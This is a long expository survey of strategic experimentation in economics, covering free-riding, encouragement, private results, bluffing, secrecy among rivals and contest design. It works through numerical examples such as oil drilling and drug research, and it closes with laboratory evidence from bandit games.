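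The learners can behave differently from one another. At a belief of 1/4, one company can drill full-time while the rest watch. The driller gets no information from the others, which is below the threshold of 1/2, and each watcher gets one unit, which is above it. With more than two companies, this produces faster learning than the symmetric equilibrium. Keller and colleagues report that Bolton and Harris found an equilibrium of this type, in which the number of experimenters changes in steps at fixed beliefs. With discounting, swapping two players' roles at pessimistic beliefs would shift all the steps at more optimistic beliefs.

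### Free information from outside

Keller and Rady assume that players also receive a little free information, at rate k₀, and the formula I/(N − 1) holds in the limit as k₀ shrinks towards zero. With no free information, the equilibrium breaks down. In the oil example with two companies, each company's drilling eventually becomes proportional to the belief p, so p falls only in proportion to 1/t when the site is bad. Spending on drilling then also falls like 1/t, so its sum over time grows without limit, and every company's total shortfall would be infinite.

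Free information is realistic in many settings. Keller and Rady mention restaurant guides and online recommendations for diners, and published patents and journal articles for research teams. Players free-ride on it just as they do on each other. Each now experiments at intensity

(I − k₀)/(N − 1)

when this lies between 0 and 1, and stops altogether when I falls to k₀. That stopping point is the same for two players as for two hundred, which is another sign that encouragement is absent.

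More free information can slow learning down. At a belief of 1/4, two companies with almost no outside information each drill 0.5 units, for a total of one. If outsiders supply 0.1 units for free, each company cuts its drilling to 0.4, and the total, including the free part, falls to 0.9. If outsiders supply 0.5, both companies stop drilling and the total is 0.5. Learning is faster than it was with almost no outside information only when the free supply exceeds one unit.

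The companies don't lose from this. As long as they drill part-time, what they save on drilling offsets the longer wait, and their shortfall per unit of information equals the cost of a trial, s − m, whatever the size of k₀. But a public body that publishes data to speed up discovery might slow it down, at least until it publishes enough to replace the private trials completely.

The calculation assumes that the public body publishes its results for free whatever the companies do. If it stopped publishing once the companies gave up, or published only when they did their share, the companies' incentives would be different.

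### When there is always something better to find

Learners' gains are limited in all these games because the best possible outcome is to know for certain that the risky arm is good. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) argues that this is partly why free-riding outweighs encouragement in large groups. In the symmetric equilibrium of Bolton and Harris's 1999 model, each player's experimentation at beliefs below the myopic cut-off shrinks to zero as the group grows, because additional players strengthen the incentive to free-ride more than they strengthen encouragement.

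Li's own model removes the ceiling. Possible technologies lie along a line, and players can extend the explored part only step by step. Quality varies along the line like a random walk with upward or downward drift. At each moment a player divides her effort between exploring, which earns nothing directly, and using the best technology found so far, which earns a payoff that grows exponentially with its quality. Everyone sees the results and may use any technology that anyone has found.

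Players keep exploring through a run of disappointing results until the gap in quality between the best technology and the latest one becomes too wide. In every Markov perfect equilibrium, at least one player keeps exploring at gaps where a lone explorer would have stopped. A new record raises everyone's payoff and brings the others back to exploring, and the pioneer values their next discoveries because she can use them too. Both conditions for encouragement are therefore met, and the second always is, because no discovery is final.

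With Li's illustrative parameter values, encouragement is much stronger than in the oil example. By Li's formulas for the stopping gaps, a lone explorer gives up when the latest technology would yield only 22 per cent as much as the best one. Two self-interested players continue until it would yield 15 per cent, and a team of two until it would yield 8 per cent. Measured by the gap, encouragement moves the players about 40 per cent of the way from the lone optimum to the team optimum, compared with about 9 per cent in the Poisson example, measured by cut-off beliefs.

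Free-riding still takes over as the group grows in this illustration. With four or more players, exploration in the symmetric equilibrium always stops when the latest technology would pay 13.5 per cent as much as the best, and each player's payoff is the same whatever the group's size. Four players acting as a team would continue until the figure was about 2 per cent. Beyond four players, each newcomer leads the others to cut back so much that the group explores less in total.

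Li finds that encouragement overcomes free-riding in large groups only if the expected payoff from technologies also rises with distance along the line and the players are patient enough. The expected payoff may rise even when typical quality declines with distance, because payoffs are exponential in quality and a few brilliant technologies can outweigh many poor ones. When both conditions hold, the range of gaps at which everybody explores full-time grows without limit as players join.

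Patience thus strengthens encouragement in Li's model, because a larger and more persistent group ends up with better technologies and patient players put more weight on those distant gains. In the undiscounted game, complete patience eliminated encouragement because the learners were certain to discover the truth eventually, and others' actions could only affect how soon.

If the players take turns exploring when prospects are poor, they keep exploring at ever wider gaps as the group grows, even if they are impatient. But they may explore so slowly that most of the possible gain is lost.

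How far this applies to real research depends on whether there is a limit to how good a field's results can get. Li's motivating examples, such as crop breeding and digital electronics, improved in small steps over a long period. A drug that either works or doesn't is closer to the exponential bandit.

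## Sharing actions without sharing results

In the exponential bandit, there is no encouragement effect when results are public, but one can arise if each company sees whether the other is drilling but not what it finds. A company that has found only dry wells can keep drilling, and the other may conclude that the first has struck oil and start drilling too.

In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (2026), a revision of their 2025 paper, Renault, Solan and Vieille work out how much extra experimentation this produces. In their model, two players take turns choosing an arm, once each per period. The safe arm has a payoff of zero, and one success on the risky arm still proves that the arm is good.

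Suppose that each well costs 1 and that a well at a good site pays 10 with probability 0.2, so a good site is worth 1 a year after costs. The companies value next year's payoff at 0.9 of the same payoff today, and they start with a belief of 1/2 that the site is good. Each dry well multiplies the odds that the site is good by 0.8. A lone company gives up once its belief falls below 0.263, which takes five dry wells. A team of two should give up below 0.176, which takes seven. With public results, two self-interested companies give up after exactly five dry wells between them, because they move one at a time, which rules out the extra trial that Heidhues and colleagues allow for.

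### Persistence as good news

Renault and colleagues prove that when results are private, the number of trials on a bad arm in every Nash equilibrium is at least the number with public results. A company that has watched its partner drill three wells does not know whether they were dry. At worst, it concludes that they were, and then it believes what it would with public results. Any chance that the partner has succeeded makes it more optimistic. So if it would keep drilling with public results, it has at least as much reason to when it sees only the rigs.

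Renault and colleagues show that two unsuccessful companies cannot both drill forever, each taking the other's persistence as proof of a strike. If both were sure to continue whatever they found, neither could learn anything from the other's drilling. Each would learn only from its own dry wells, and would grow less confident of finding oil until it gave up.

A company can also bluff. Suppose that company B has just stopped drilling, so company A knows that B's wells were all dry. A's wells were dry too, but B doesn't know this. If B expects A to stop unless it has struck oil, A can drill one more well to convince B that it has, and B resumes drilling. A then stops, which reveals the bluff. B continues if its new well struck oil and stops if it was dry, so A learns the result by watching B. A has paid for one well and learned the results of two, the second with a year's delay.

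In the example, at a belief of p, the bluff lowers A's payoff by 0.1(1 − 2p), where 0.1 is the weight of one year in a stream of payoffs that lasts forever. A's own result is worth 0.18p to it and B's is worth 0.13p. Without B's result, A should stop when its belief falls to 0.263. With B's result, A should continue until its belief falls to 0.196. Renault and colleagues call this lower figure the encouragement cut-off. It is always within two failures of the team's cut-off, because the bluffer and the team both weigh the loss from one trial against roughly twice the usual benefit. The bluffer gets two results by running one trial, and in a team two members benefit from one result.

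The encouragement cut-off sets both a minimum and a maximum number of trials, at least in equilibria where nobody randomises. The companies cannot stop at a belief above the cut-off, because one of them would then gain by bluffing. No company drills once its own belief is below the cut-off, and its own dry wells alone will eventually bring its belief that low, however much its partner drills. In the example, seven dry wells are enough, so the companies drill at least seven wells between them and at most fourteen.

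The general theorem puts the number of trials between two fewer than the team optimum and twice the team optimum. The 2025 version's abstract gave the lower limit as the team optimum, which is slightly too strong. The upper limit cannot be lowered, because every ratio below two occurs for some parameters.

However, the example has no equilibrium without randomising, so the range of seven to fourteen does not describe what these companies would do. Suppose that both know of five dry wells, and that A drills a sixth, also dry, while B holds back. A's belief is now 0.208. If A would stop after this dry well, then drilling again would convince B that A had struck oil, and A would gain by bluffing because 0.208 is above 0.196. If A would drill again despite the dry well, B would learn nothing from another well, and A would rather stop because 0.208 is below the lone cut-off. A must therefore drill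 again only some of the time, and B must respond only some of the time.

If the companies randomise, they still drill at least five wells and sometimes drill seven or more. Renault and colleagues work out one such equilibrium for other parameters. In it, the players make one, two or three trials, compared with one when results are public and two at the team optimum. They also note that there are no equilibria without randomising when players are very patient, unless a good arm succeeds at almost every trial. The bound therefore does not cover many cases with patient learners.

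### Talking as well as watching

These bluffs work only because time comes in discrete steps. In continuous time, a player could switch arms for an instant without losing any payoff, and two players could use such switches as a code to tell each other their results. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, players choose arms at the same time and can first exchange cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and that nobody can check.

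A player in this game has no reason to lie about a success. After a real success, she knows that the risky arm is good and will use it forever, so the other player's beliefs don't affect her and she may as well tell the truth. If she announces a success that she hasn't had, the other player will use the risky arm forever whatever he finds. She can then no longer learn from his choices, which are her only outside source of information. Players who talk can therefore reproduce any equilibrium of the game with public results.

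If the two players report every result immediately, they free-ride as they would if results were public. Heidhues and colleagues get more experimentation by having the players delay their reports. Both use the risky arm for as long as the team optimum requires, without reporting their results, and then report truthfully on an agreed date. If either has succeeded, both continue with the risky arm, and otherwise both stop.

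The delay helps because a company that hasn't yet seen its partner's bad results is more willing to keep drilling. Suppose the companies in the example start with a belief of 0.83. As a team, they should each drill for seven years. After six years without a strike, a company that knows only its own results has a belief of 0.56. At that belief, a well more than pays for itself in the current year, so the company keeps drilling. If it had also seen its partner's six dry wells, its belief would be 0.25 and it would already want to stop.

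If one player pauses early, the players immediately report their results and continue as in the game with public results, which leaves the one that paused worse off. In the example, Heidhues and colleagues' proof covers starting beliefs of about 0.83 or higher. The method works for a wider range of beliefs in larger groups, because more players finish the team's programme sooner, while each player becomes pessimistic from its own results no faster.

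With a starting belief of 1/2, the team optimum in this version of the game is for each company to drill for four years. After one dry well, a company's belief falls to 0.44. A second well then costs more than it is expected to bring in that year, so the company would rather pause and wait for its partner's report. The equilibrium in Heidhues and colleagues' paper deters this with a different threat. If a company pauses before the agreed date, its partner concludes that the company has struck oil. The partner then drills forever without reporting anything, so the company that paused can learn nothing more from its partner.

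It is odd for the partner to infer from a pause that the company has struck oil, since such a company would have the least reason to stop drilling. Bayes' rule allows this belief because nobody pauses in equilibrium and the rule does not restrict beliefs after events of probability zero. Heidhues and colleagues' rationale is that only a player who already knew the arm was good would be so careless. But they concede that readers may not find such beliefs fully convincing, so they also construct the equilibrium for optimistic players, which does not need them. Renault and colleagues rule these beliefs out. In their equilibria, a player who returns to the safe arm reveals that all her trials failed.

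If the disputed beliefs are allowed and periods are short enough, the players can reach the team optimum from any starting belief above the team's cut-off. Without those beliefs, Heidhues and colleagues' method requires a starting belief above the myopic cut-off, however short the periods are.

The same kind of belief can support too many trials when the players cannot talk. Two companies could agree to drill a fixed number of wells each, after which a company carries on if it has struck oil and stops if it has not. Each then learns about the other's results from its action on that date instead of from a report. A company is willing to drill past its own cut-off because it expects to see all its partner's results at once. Renault and colleagues find such Nash equilibria with about 2.3 times as many trials as the team optimum. These equilibria depend on each player using the risky arm forever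 if she sees her partner stop early.

### Quitting for good

In all these games a player can pause, watch and come back, but many decisions to stop are harder to reverse. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007), in *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems*, study two players who see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs, and who can never return to the risky arm once they leave it. They prove that all equilibria are in cut-off strategies. A working version of the paper gives the example of venture capital firms investing in a new industry. Each firm knows how profitable its own companies are, but may know only how many of its competitors are still investing.

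Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2010), in *On Games of Strategic Experimentation*, compare this situation with one in which the players also see each other's results. A player about to quit will wait a moment longer only if something might happen in that moment to change her mind. When results are public, the other player's success could change it, so players stay at beliefs below the lone cut-off. When only actions are public, the one thing she might see is the other player leaving, which would be bad news and only confirm her decision. Her own success is then the only event worth waiting for, as it would be if she were alone, so she quits exactly at the lone cut-off.

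This result is about the belief at which she quits, so the number of trials can still be large. While the other player stays, it is mildly good news, so she reaches the cut-off later than she would alone. The table applies their formulas to the first oil example, which has a starting belief of 1/2, a lone cut-off of 1/3 and a team cut-off of 1/4.

| What two companies see, if they can only quit for good | Total years of drilling without a strike | Payoff to each |
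|---|---|---|
| Their own results only | 13.9 | 1.125 |
| Each other's actions | more than 13.9 | 1.125 |
| Each other's actions and results | 6.9 to 11.0 | 1.177 to 1.192 |

In the middle row, each company in the symmetric equilibrium picks a random quitting date after 6.9 years, which is when a lone company would quit. It expects the same payoff from each of those dates, including the earliest, when it has learned nothing from its partner. Watching its partner therefore doesn't raise its expected payoff above what it would get alone. The companies also drill longer than a team would.

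With results public, the best equilibrium is the team optimum. Even the worst equilibrium gives each company 1.177, more than the 1.147 from part-time drilling when both can leave and return. The companies are better off without the option to return because neither can wait out the costly stretch and then rejoin. A company that drills pays for one well and learns from two, which is the same trade-off a team faces.

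Irreversibility also explains the difference from Renault and colleagues' game, where a bluff can bring back a partner who has stopped. In this game, a partner who stops can never return, so the remaining player has no one to encourage by bluffing.

### Seeing results but not effort

*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) finds that partners in a joint project work too little and too late when they learn of every success but cannot see one another's effort. Until the project succeeds, their effort dwindles but never stops, and larger teams take longer to succeed. Deadlines help, but better monitoring may not.

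Surprisingly, monitoring might not help, because visible effort can discourage the others in a way that hidden effort cannot. If a partner visibly works hard without success, everybody becomes more pessimistic and works less afterwards. If she visibly slacks, the others stay optimistic and do more of the work later.

The argument reverses when the only possible news is bad. Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, study a new technology that is cheaper than the old one unless it has a hidden flaw, in which case it occasionally breaks down. Everyone hears of any breakdown, and a single one proves the flaw, but no one sees who else is using the technology. New medical devices are one of their examples.

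As long as nothing breaks down, the players become more optimistic, so free-riding here means waiting for others to go first. A player will start at once if the other plans to wait a long time, and will wait if the other plans to start soon. For any pair of fixed starting dates, at least one player would want to change theirs, so in equilibrium they choose their dates at random.

Suppose that two hospitals think a new device has an even chance of being flawed. A flawed device would break down about once a year, and its breakdowns would cost five times as much as using the old device. The hospitals discount at ten per cent a year. A lone hospital would start using the new device at once. With two, Bonatti and Hörner's formulas give each hospital a 17.5 per cent chance of starting at once and a 25 per cent chance of waiting 2.6 years. Adding a third hospital lowers the chance that at least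 one of them starts at once from 32 to 24 per cent. Additional players slow learning and make nobody better off.

A period without breakdowns is also ambiguous, because the device may be sound or the other hospitals may not have started using it. A hospital that started early has more reason to think that the device is sound, so the hospitals end up with different beliefs although they have all heard the same news.

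Publishing who uses the device would help in this case. If a hospital visibly starts using it and has no breakdown, the others become more optimistic and start their own trials sooner. Bonatti and Hörner suggest that this helps explain why regulators promote such disclosure, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with a system that tracks both the use and the outcomes of medical devices.

### When hidden results help the players

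More trials help only up to the team optimum. The table compares two cases of Renault and colleagues' model that do have an equilibrium without randomising. In the first, a good arm pays 2 with probability 0.7, the discount factor (the weight on the next period's payoff) is 0.9, and the starting belief is 0.47. In the second, a good arm pays 10 with probability 0.3, and the discount factor and starting belief are both 0.5. A trial costs 1 in both cases. The table gives average payoffs per period, with the first player's listed first.

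| What the players see | Case 1: trials on a bad arm | Case 1: payoffs | Case 2: trials on a bad arm | Case 2: payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own results only | 2 | 0.084, 0.084 | 6 | 0.520, 0.520 |
| Each other's actions | 2 | 0.116, 0.120 | 6 | 0.534, 0.548 |
| Each other's actions and results | 1 | 0.084, 0.132 | 3 | 0.539, 0.579 |
| Team optimum | 2 | 0.120, 0.120 | 4 | 0.565, 0.565 |

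(The third row uses the equilibrium in which the players run their trials one after another without pausing.)

In the first case, hiding results brings the players close to the team optimum. When results are public, the first player runs the only trial and the second learns from it without running his own, so the first is no better off than she would be alone. When the second player cannot see her result, he runs his own trial. He ends up slightly worse off than if he could free ride, but she ends up much better off.

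In the second case, both players are worse off when results are hidden than when they are public. Four failures would be enough for a team to stop, but neither player knows about the other's failures, so each runs a third trial.

In both cases, players who see only actions run as many trials as they would under private learning, and each finds out at the end whether the other succeeded. The duplication does little harm when one good trial nearly settles the question. When learning takes many trials, an equilibrium of this form, if one exists, has close to twice as many trials as the team optimum. Players who can talk avoid the extra trials by setting the reporting date at the team optimum.

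These comparisons also assume that the players start with the same belief. In *Social learning via actions in bandit environments*, Narayanan (2022) studies equilibria in which players see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs, and leave the risky arm one after another as they become pessimistic. Whether a player explores more or less than she would alone depends on whether all the players started with the same belief, and the most optimistic player always explores too little.

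## Sharing between rivals who lose when the other learns

In the games so far, one player's success did not hurt the other. The oil companies drilled too little because each hoped to learn from the other's wells, but neither lost anything if the other struck oil. Between rivals, a player who runs a trial at her own expense may fall behind if the other learns from it. That lowers the value of a trial and gives a player a reason to hide what she has found.

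### Putting a weight on the other player's reward

Brânzei and Peres model both rivals and partners using a cooperation weight. In every round, Alice and Bob each choose an arm and see the other's choice but not the other's reward. Each maximises their own total reward plus the weight times the other's total. At a weight of −1 the game is zero-sum, so only the gap between their totals matters, as it might for two firms in a saturated market. At 0 the players are neutral, like all the players in earlier sections. At 1 they are partners who want the largest joint total. Brânzei and Peres suggest ants and bees as an example, since members of a colony are nearly genetically identical.

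Every trial succeeds, which is worth 1, or fails. The safe arm has a known success rate, s. The benchmark is the risky arm's Gittins index, G, which here is the safe success rate that leaves a lone player indifferent between the arms. G is higher than the risky arm's average success rate, m.

Suppose, as with the wells in the previous section, that a good risky arm succeeds 20 per cent of the time, a bad one never does, the two are equally likely, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Then m is 0.10. If the safe arm's success rate is G, trying the risky arm once gives up G − 0.10 on average. The trial succeeds with probability 0.10, and the player then gains 0.20 − G in every later round. Those later rounds are together worth nine rounds today, so the expected gain is 0.9(0.20 − G). Setting this equal to G − 0.10 gives an index of 0.147.

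The table applies Brânzei and Peres's results to this example.

| Players | At least one explores if the safe arm's success rate is below | Nobody explores if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals (weight −1) | 0.104 | 0.125 |
| One player alone | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Neutral players (weight 0) | 0.147 | no general limit, but never exploring is an equilibrium above 0.147 |
| Partners (weight 1) | 0.163 | 0.195 |

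The 0.163 threshold for partners comes from a plan in which Alice tries the risky arm once and stays on it only if she succeeds, and Bob joins her when he sees her stay. Her success then benefits both players, Bob one round later, and the plan is worthwhile as long as s is below 0.163.

### A lead that lasts one round

Rivals explore less than a lone player because the lead from a discovery doesn't last. Suppose the safe arm succeeds 13 per cent of the time, and trying the other arm once lowers Alice's expected payoff in that round by 0.03. If she plays alone, the trial is worth 0.063 to her, because it gives her a one-in-ten chance of gaining 0.07 in every later round. Now add a rival, Bob, who stays on the safe arm until Alice explores, waits one more round, and from then on repeats her previous move. If her trial succeeds, she is ahead for one round before Bob joins her on the better arm.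 The chance of that lead is worth only 0.0063, about a fifth of the payoff she gives up.

Alice could try something more elaborate, such as carrying on after a failure. Brânzei and Peres prove that no plan beats this copying strategy if s is above

(δm + G)/(1 + δ),

where δ is the discount factor. Bob's moves are copies of her own, so she learns nothing from them and can do no better than a lone player. Bob meanwhile collects the same rewards one round later without having paid for the first trial. In the example the limit is 0.125, and for very patient players it lies halfway between m and G.

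Bob never has to carry out this plan, but he must be ready to, because if he stayed on the safe arm whatever Alice did, she could come out ahead by following the policy that is best for a lone player.

Rivals still look ahead to some extent, though, and explore when s is a little above m, up to at least m + δv/2, where v is the variance of the risky arm's success rate. Bob sees Alice's choices but not her rewards, so she can keep him unsure of her results by sometimes staying on the risky arm after a failure. With public rewards she loses this advantage, and Brânzei and Peres note that each rival should then use the arm with the higher average. So when results are public, pure rivals have no reason to give up immediate reward for information. Players who do not compete free-ride on public results, but they still experiment down to the lone cut-off.

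Neutral players do better together than alone, at least when s lies between the rivals' limit and the Gittins index. Bob can wait for Alice to explore and then play as a pure rival would, which earns him more than she gets. Since she gets at least what a lone player would, he gets more than a lone player. This argument requires a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium the players can hold each other to the lone optimum by threatening to stay on the safe arm forever after any deviation.

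In every Nash equilibrium, two players end up on the same arm in the long run, whether they are rivals or neutral. Neutral players do so because one who keeps using the risky arm eventually learns how good it is, and her persistence convinces the other. Brânzei and Peres point out that the players may still settle on the worse arm, since both may give up on a good risky arm after bad luck.

Partners need not settle on one arm in a Nash equilibrium. Even if both know that the risky arm is better, Bob could use the safe arm every hundredth round because he cares about Alice's reward and she threatens to switch to the safe arm for good if he stops. The threat is not credible and both would gain if she dropped it, so this is more a weakness of Nash equilibrium than a prediction of how partners would behave.

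The results on exploration cover only the weights −1, 0 and 1. Most competing firms lose something when a rival learns, but less than the rival gains, so the results do not show whether they explore more or less than they would alone.

### Hiding dead ends

Other rivals race for a prize that goes to the first to succeed. In mathematics, Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years and published old papers every six months to keep colleagues from guessing what he was doing. In the Polymath Project, by contrast, 27 mathematicians posted their ideas, including the failed ones, on a public blog and solved a hard problem in 37 days.

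*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) uses this contrast to introduce a race between two firms. Both start on a risky line of research that may lead to a large prize or a dead end. There is also a safe line with a smaller, certain prize. Everyone sees a success, for instance because the winner patents it, but neither firm sees the other's dead end or which line the other is working on.

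A firm that finds a dead end has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose that each firm spends $10 million a year and takes two years on average to get a result on either line. The safe prize is $60 million, and the risky line is in fact a dead end. One of the two firms will discover this after a year on average. (The example ignores discounting and assumes that a firm without news stays on the risky line.)

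If the discoverer tells its rival, both move to the safe line. Each has an even chance of the prize and expects to spend $10 million, for a net gain of $20 million. If it says nothing, it works on the safe line alone while its rival keeps pursuing the dead end. Half the time it wins the prize before the rival learns of its mistake. Otherwise they race for the prize on equal terms.

| | Discoverer tells | Discoverer stays silent |
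|---|---|---|
| Discoverer's chance of the safe prize | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Discoverer's expected net gain | $20 million | $30 million |
| Rival's expected net gain | $20 million | 0 |
| Rival's further spending on the dead end | 0 | $10 million |

The discoverer gains $10 million by staying silent, and the rival loses $20 million. The $10 million difference is the cost of the rival's extra year on a line of research that the discoverer already knew was useless.

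The rival would pay to avoid this. A payment of $10 million would make the discoverer willing to report and leave the rival $10 million better off. But the firms can't easily make this trade themselves, because once the buyer hears which line is dead, it no longer needs to pay. Akcigit and Liu therefore propose a mediator who collects deposits in advance and pays for verified dead ends.

Secrecy also does harm when nobody has found anything. In this race a result arrives equally fast whether the risky line is good or bad, so a lone firm learns nothing from a lack of results. With a rival, silence is bad news, since the rival would have announced a success but not a dead end. Starting from a belief p₀ that the line is good, a firm's belief after t years without news is

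p₀ / [1 + (1 − p₀)λt],

where λ is the rate at which its rival gets results. The slower firm has the faster rival, so it loses confidence sooner, and at some point it moves to the safe line although the risky one may be good. If the firms shared everything, neither would leave before one of them had a result.

Akcigit and Liu illustrate the size of these losses with figures based on reports by the American drug industry's trade association. The slower firm starts with a belief of 17 per cent and gives up after 36 months without news, when its belief has fallen to about 6 per cent. For each successful drug, the two firms together spend 14.9 years and $499 million on risky research, compared with 11 years and $382 million if they shared results. These figures come from simulations of the model, so they show only how large the waste could be.

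Akcigit and Liu find that firms hide their dead ends even if the safe line is worth just $1 more than it costs, and that the expected loss is then $19.3 million, or 12 per cent of what the firms could earn together. A firm with nothing else at stake will hide a result for a dollar, but it would also reveal the result for very little. They calculate that payments of 50 and 20 cents would be enough. A modest professional reward for publishing failures could therefore outweigh a weak motive for secrecy, but it would do much less in the example above, where silence is worth $10 million.

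### Publishing too soon

Scientists often also have to choose between publishing a modest finding now and holding out for a breakthrough. Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2023), in *The effects of rivalry on scientific progress under public vs private learning*, study two researchers who face this choice. The first to publish gets the value of her best result, and the other gets nothing.

Suppose that two researchers each have a modest result, that a breakthrough is worth ten times as much, and that each round of delay reduces the value of a result by ten per cent. If they were working together, continuing would be worthwhile if the chance of a breakthrough in the next round was above 1.2 per cent. If they are rivals and each expects the other to publish next round, a researcher who waits has only an even chance of getting any credit, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of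 a breakthrough is at least 13.6 per cent.

Making results public can shorten or prolong research. A researcher who can't see that her rival has something to publish may worry less about being beaten, and Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani found earlier that secrecy can prolong research for this reason. But researchers who see each other's results can base their decisions to stop on the same evidence. Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues find that public results lead to more experimentation and higher welfare when it is very uncertain whether a breakthrough is possible, when breakthroughs are rare even if possible, and when many experiments produce nothing. They think much of science meets these conditions. If every experiment produced a result, secret and public results would lead to the same outcome, because each researcher could work out how many results the other had.

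### What the organiser of a contest should reveal

An organiser who offers a prize can decide what the contestants learn about one another. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) consider an organiser who wants one success, has a fixed prize, and doesn't know whether the task is possible. They show that announcing nothing until the end and splitting the prize equally among all who succeeded can be better than the obvious design, which is to announce any success at once and give the winner everything.

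Here is their two-period example with numbers filled in. Two contestants think the task has an even chance of being possible. If it is, a contestant who works in a period succeeds with probability 2/3. Working costs 8 per period, and the prize is 100. Both contestants work in the first period under either design.

If neither succeeds in the public contest, each knows that both have failed, and their belief that the task is possible falls to 1/10. Even if the other contestant had stopped, working again would bring only 1/10 × 2/3 × 100, or about 6.7, so both give up.

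In the hidden contest, a contestant who has failed doesn't know how the other did. There is a 1/6 chance that the other has succeeded. In that case the task is certainly possible, and a second attempt would win half the prize with probability 2/3, which gives it an expected value of 33. If the other has failed too, a second attempt is worth 4.4. Overall, the expected value of a second attempt is therefore 9.3, which is more than the cost of 8, so both keep working. The chance that somebody succeeds rises from 44 to 49 per cent.

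The organiser has to change both rules together. If she hides results but still gives everything to the first winner, a second attempt is worth nothing whenever the other contestant has already succeeded, so its expected value falls to 3.7. If she splits the prize but publishes results, contestants who know that everybody has failed are just as discouraged as before.

In the full model, with two contestants, the hidden contest draws out more experimentation exactly when

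λw/2 > c,

where λ is the rate of success on a possible task, w is the prize and c is the cost of working per unit of time. Under this condition, a contestant who knew that the other had succeeded would still work for half the prize. With N contestants, the hidden contest is better if even a share of 1/N would be worth working for, and the public contest is better if half the prize would not be. In between, the best design in a broad class is to split the prize and make an announcement once a certain number of contestants have succeeded.

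Contestants might undo the secrecy by announcing their own successes. Halac and colleagues find that they would not when a share of 1/N is worth working for, because the news would encourage the others and reduce the announcer's share. If the shares were too small to be worth pursuing, an announcement could drive the others out, so a contestant might want to make one.

This organiser ignores the effort wasted in the hidden contest when some contestants keep working after somebody has already succeeded. If the prize equals the innovation's full value to society, the public winner-takes-all contest is efficient once the contestants' costs are also counted. The case for the hidden contest is therefore strongest when the innovation is worth much more than the organiser can pay.

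Players hide their failures in both the hidden contest and Akcigit and Liu's race, but hearing nothing affects them in opposite ways. Firms in the race announce their successes, so silence suggests that the rival has found a dead end. In the contest nobody announces anything, so a silent rival may have succeeded.

### Learning from a rival's exit

Firms that share nothing may still notice when a competitor closes a laboratory. In *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010), two firms race for a prize after each receives a private signal about how promising the project is. Each then sees only whether the other is still in the race, and a firm that leaves can't return.

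A rival that stays must have had a fairly good signal, so each firm is encouraged by the other's presence. When the rival leaves, the remaining firm can work out from the date how good the rival's signal was, and it is always worse than the remaining firm had assumed. If the remaining firm was planning to leave soon anyway, it leaves at once and wishes it had left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

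To illustrate their solved example, suppose that each firm has run a pilot, and that a longer pilot suggests a less promising project. Before the pilots, the firms expected 0.2 successes a year. The prize is worth ten years of research costs, so a firm should continue its research as long as it expects at least 0.1 successes a year.

Firm A's pilot took five years and firm B's took six. If both had known this, both would have given up after seven years of racing without success. If each keeps its pilot's length private, B leaves after 8.2 years. A had planned to stay until 8.9, but it works out from B's exit how long B's pilot took and leaves immediately. Each races 1.2 years longer than if they had shared this information at the start.

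Secrecy can also make B leave too soon. If A's pilot had taken only one year, B would still leave after 8.2 years, whereas with public pilots it would have stayed for nine. A would continue alone until 9.8 years had passed, so total research would be the same as with public pilots. If the firms differ in efficiency, however, secrecy can reduce the total, because the more efficient firm may leave early.

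Moscarini and Squintani propose a way for outside observers to detect private information. Firms with different costs and prospects should leave at different times if they know the same things, so if they leave together, they were probably learning from each other's exits. They mention the "fifth-generation" computer projects that Japan, the United States, Britain and a European programme started in the 1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s. But public bad news can also drive several firms out at once, and the fifth-generation machines were visibly failing to sell. The test is more convincing when one firm leaves first and no other news explains why the rest follow.

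## Evidence from laboratory games, oil fields and drug research

A company that isn't drilling may be waiting for its neighbour's results, or it may doubt that there is any oil. An outsider can't tell which. In a laboratory, researchers can separate the two explanations by telling participants the odds and having some of them play alone, with no one else's results to wait for.

### Separating free-riding from caution

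Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, had 100 volunteers in Sydney play the exponential bandit in groups of two or three. The safe arm paid 10 points a second. A good risky arm paid 2,500 points every 100 seconds on average. The subjects knew these payoffs and knew that a risky arm had an even chance of being good. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average, which took the place of discounting.

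In half of the groups, the members' risky arms were either all good or all bad. In the other half, each member's arm was good or bad independently of the others. All participants could see the choices and payoffs of others in their group, but only those in the first kind of group could learn about their own arm from them. Someone who dislikes risk or misjudges the odds should experiment equally little in both kinds of group.

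| | Pairs, common arm | Pairs, separate arms | Threes, common arm | Threes, separate arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the risky arm, whole game | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| Time on the risky arm at optimistic beliefs | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Time on the risky arm in the free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Players who kept to a single cut-off | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one member on the risky arm | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |

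The first row does not by itself show free-riding, because people who see more trials fail become pessimistic sooner. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that players with a common arm who never free-rode and stopped at the cut-off for a lone player would have spent 61 per cent of the time on the risky arm in pairs and 52 per cent in threes, almost exactly as the subjects did.

It is better to compare players with the same beliefs. With these payoffs, a lone player should stop using the risky arm at a belief of 0.23. Between that belief and about 0.34 in pairs, or 0.36 in groups of three, at least one member uses the safe arm in every Markov perfect equilibrium. In this free-riding range, subjects with a common arm used the risky arm about half the time, while subjects with separate arms used it more than three-quarters of the time.

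However, the gap was almost as wide at more optimistic beliefs, where the theory gives nobody a reason to wait. In pairs, it was 22 percentage points at those beliefs and 27 in the free-riding range, a difference that is just statistically significant. In threes, it was no wider in the free-riding range. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that subjects were aiming for the right range but missing it. Another reading is that people rely on others whenever they can, and only a small part of this follows the theory's calculation.

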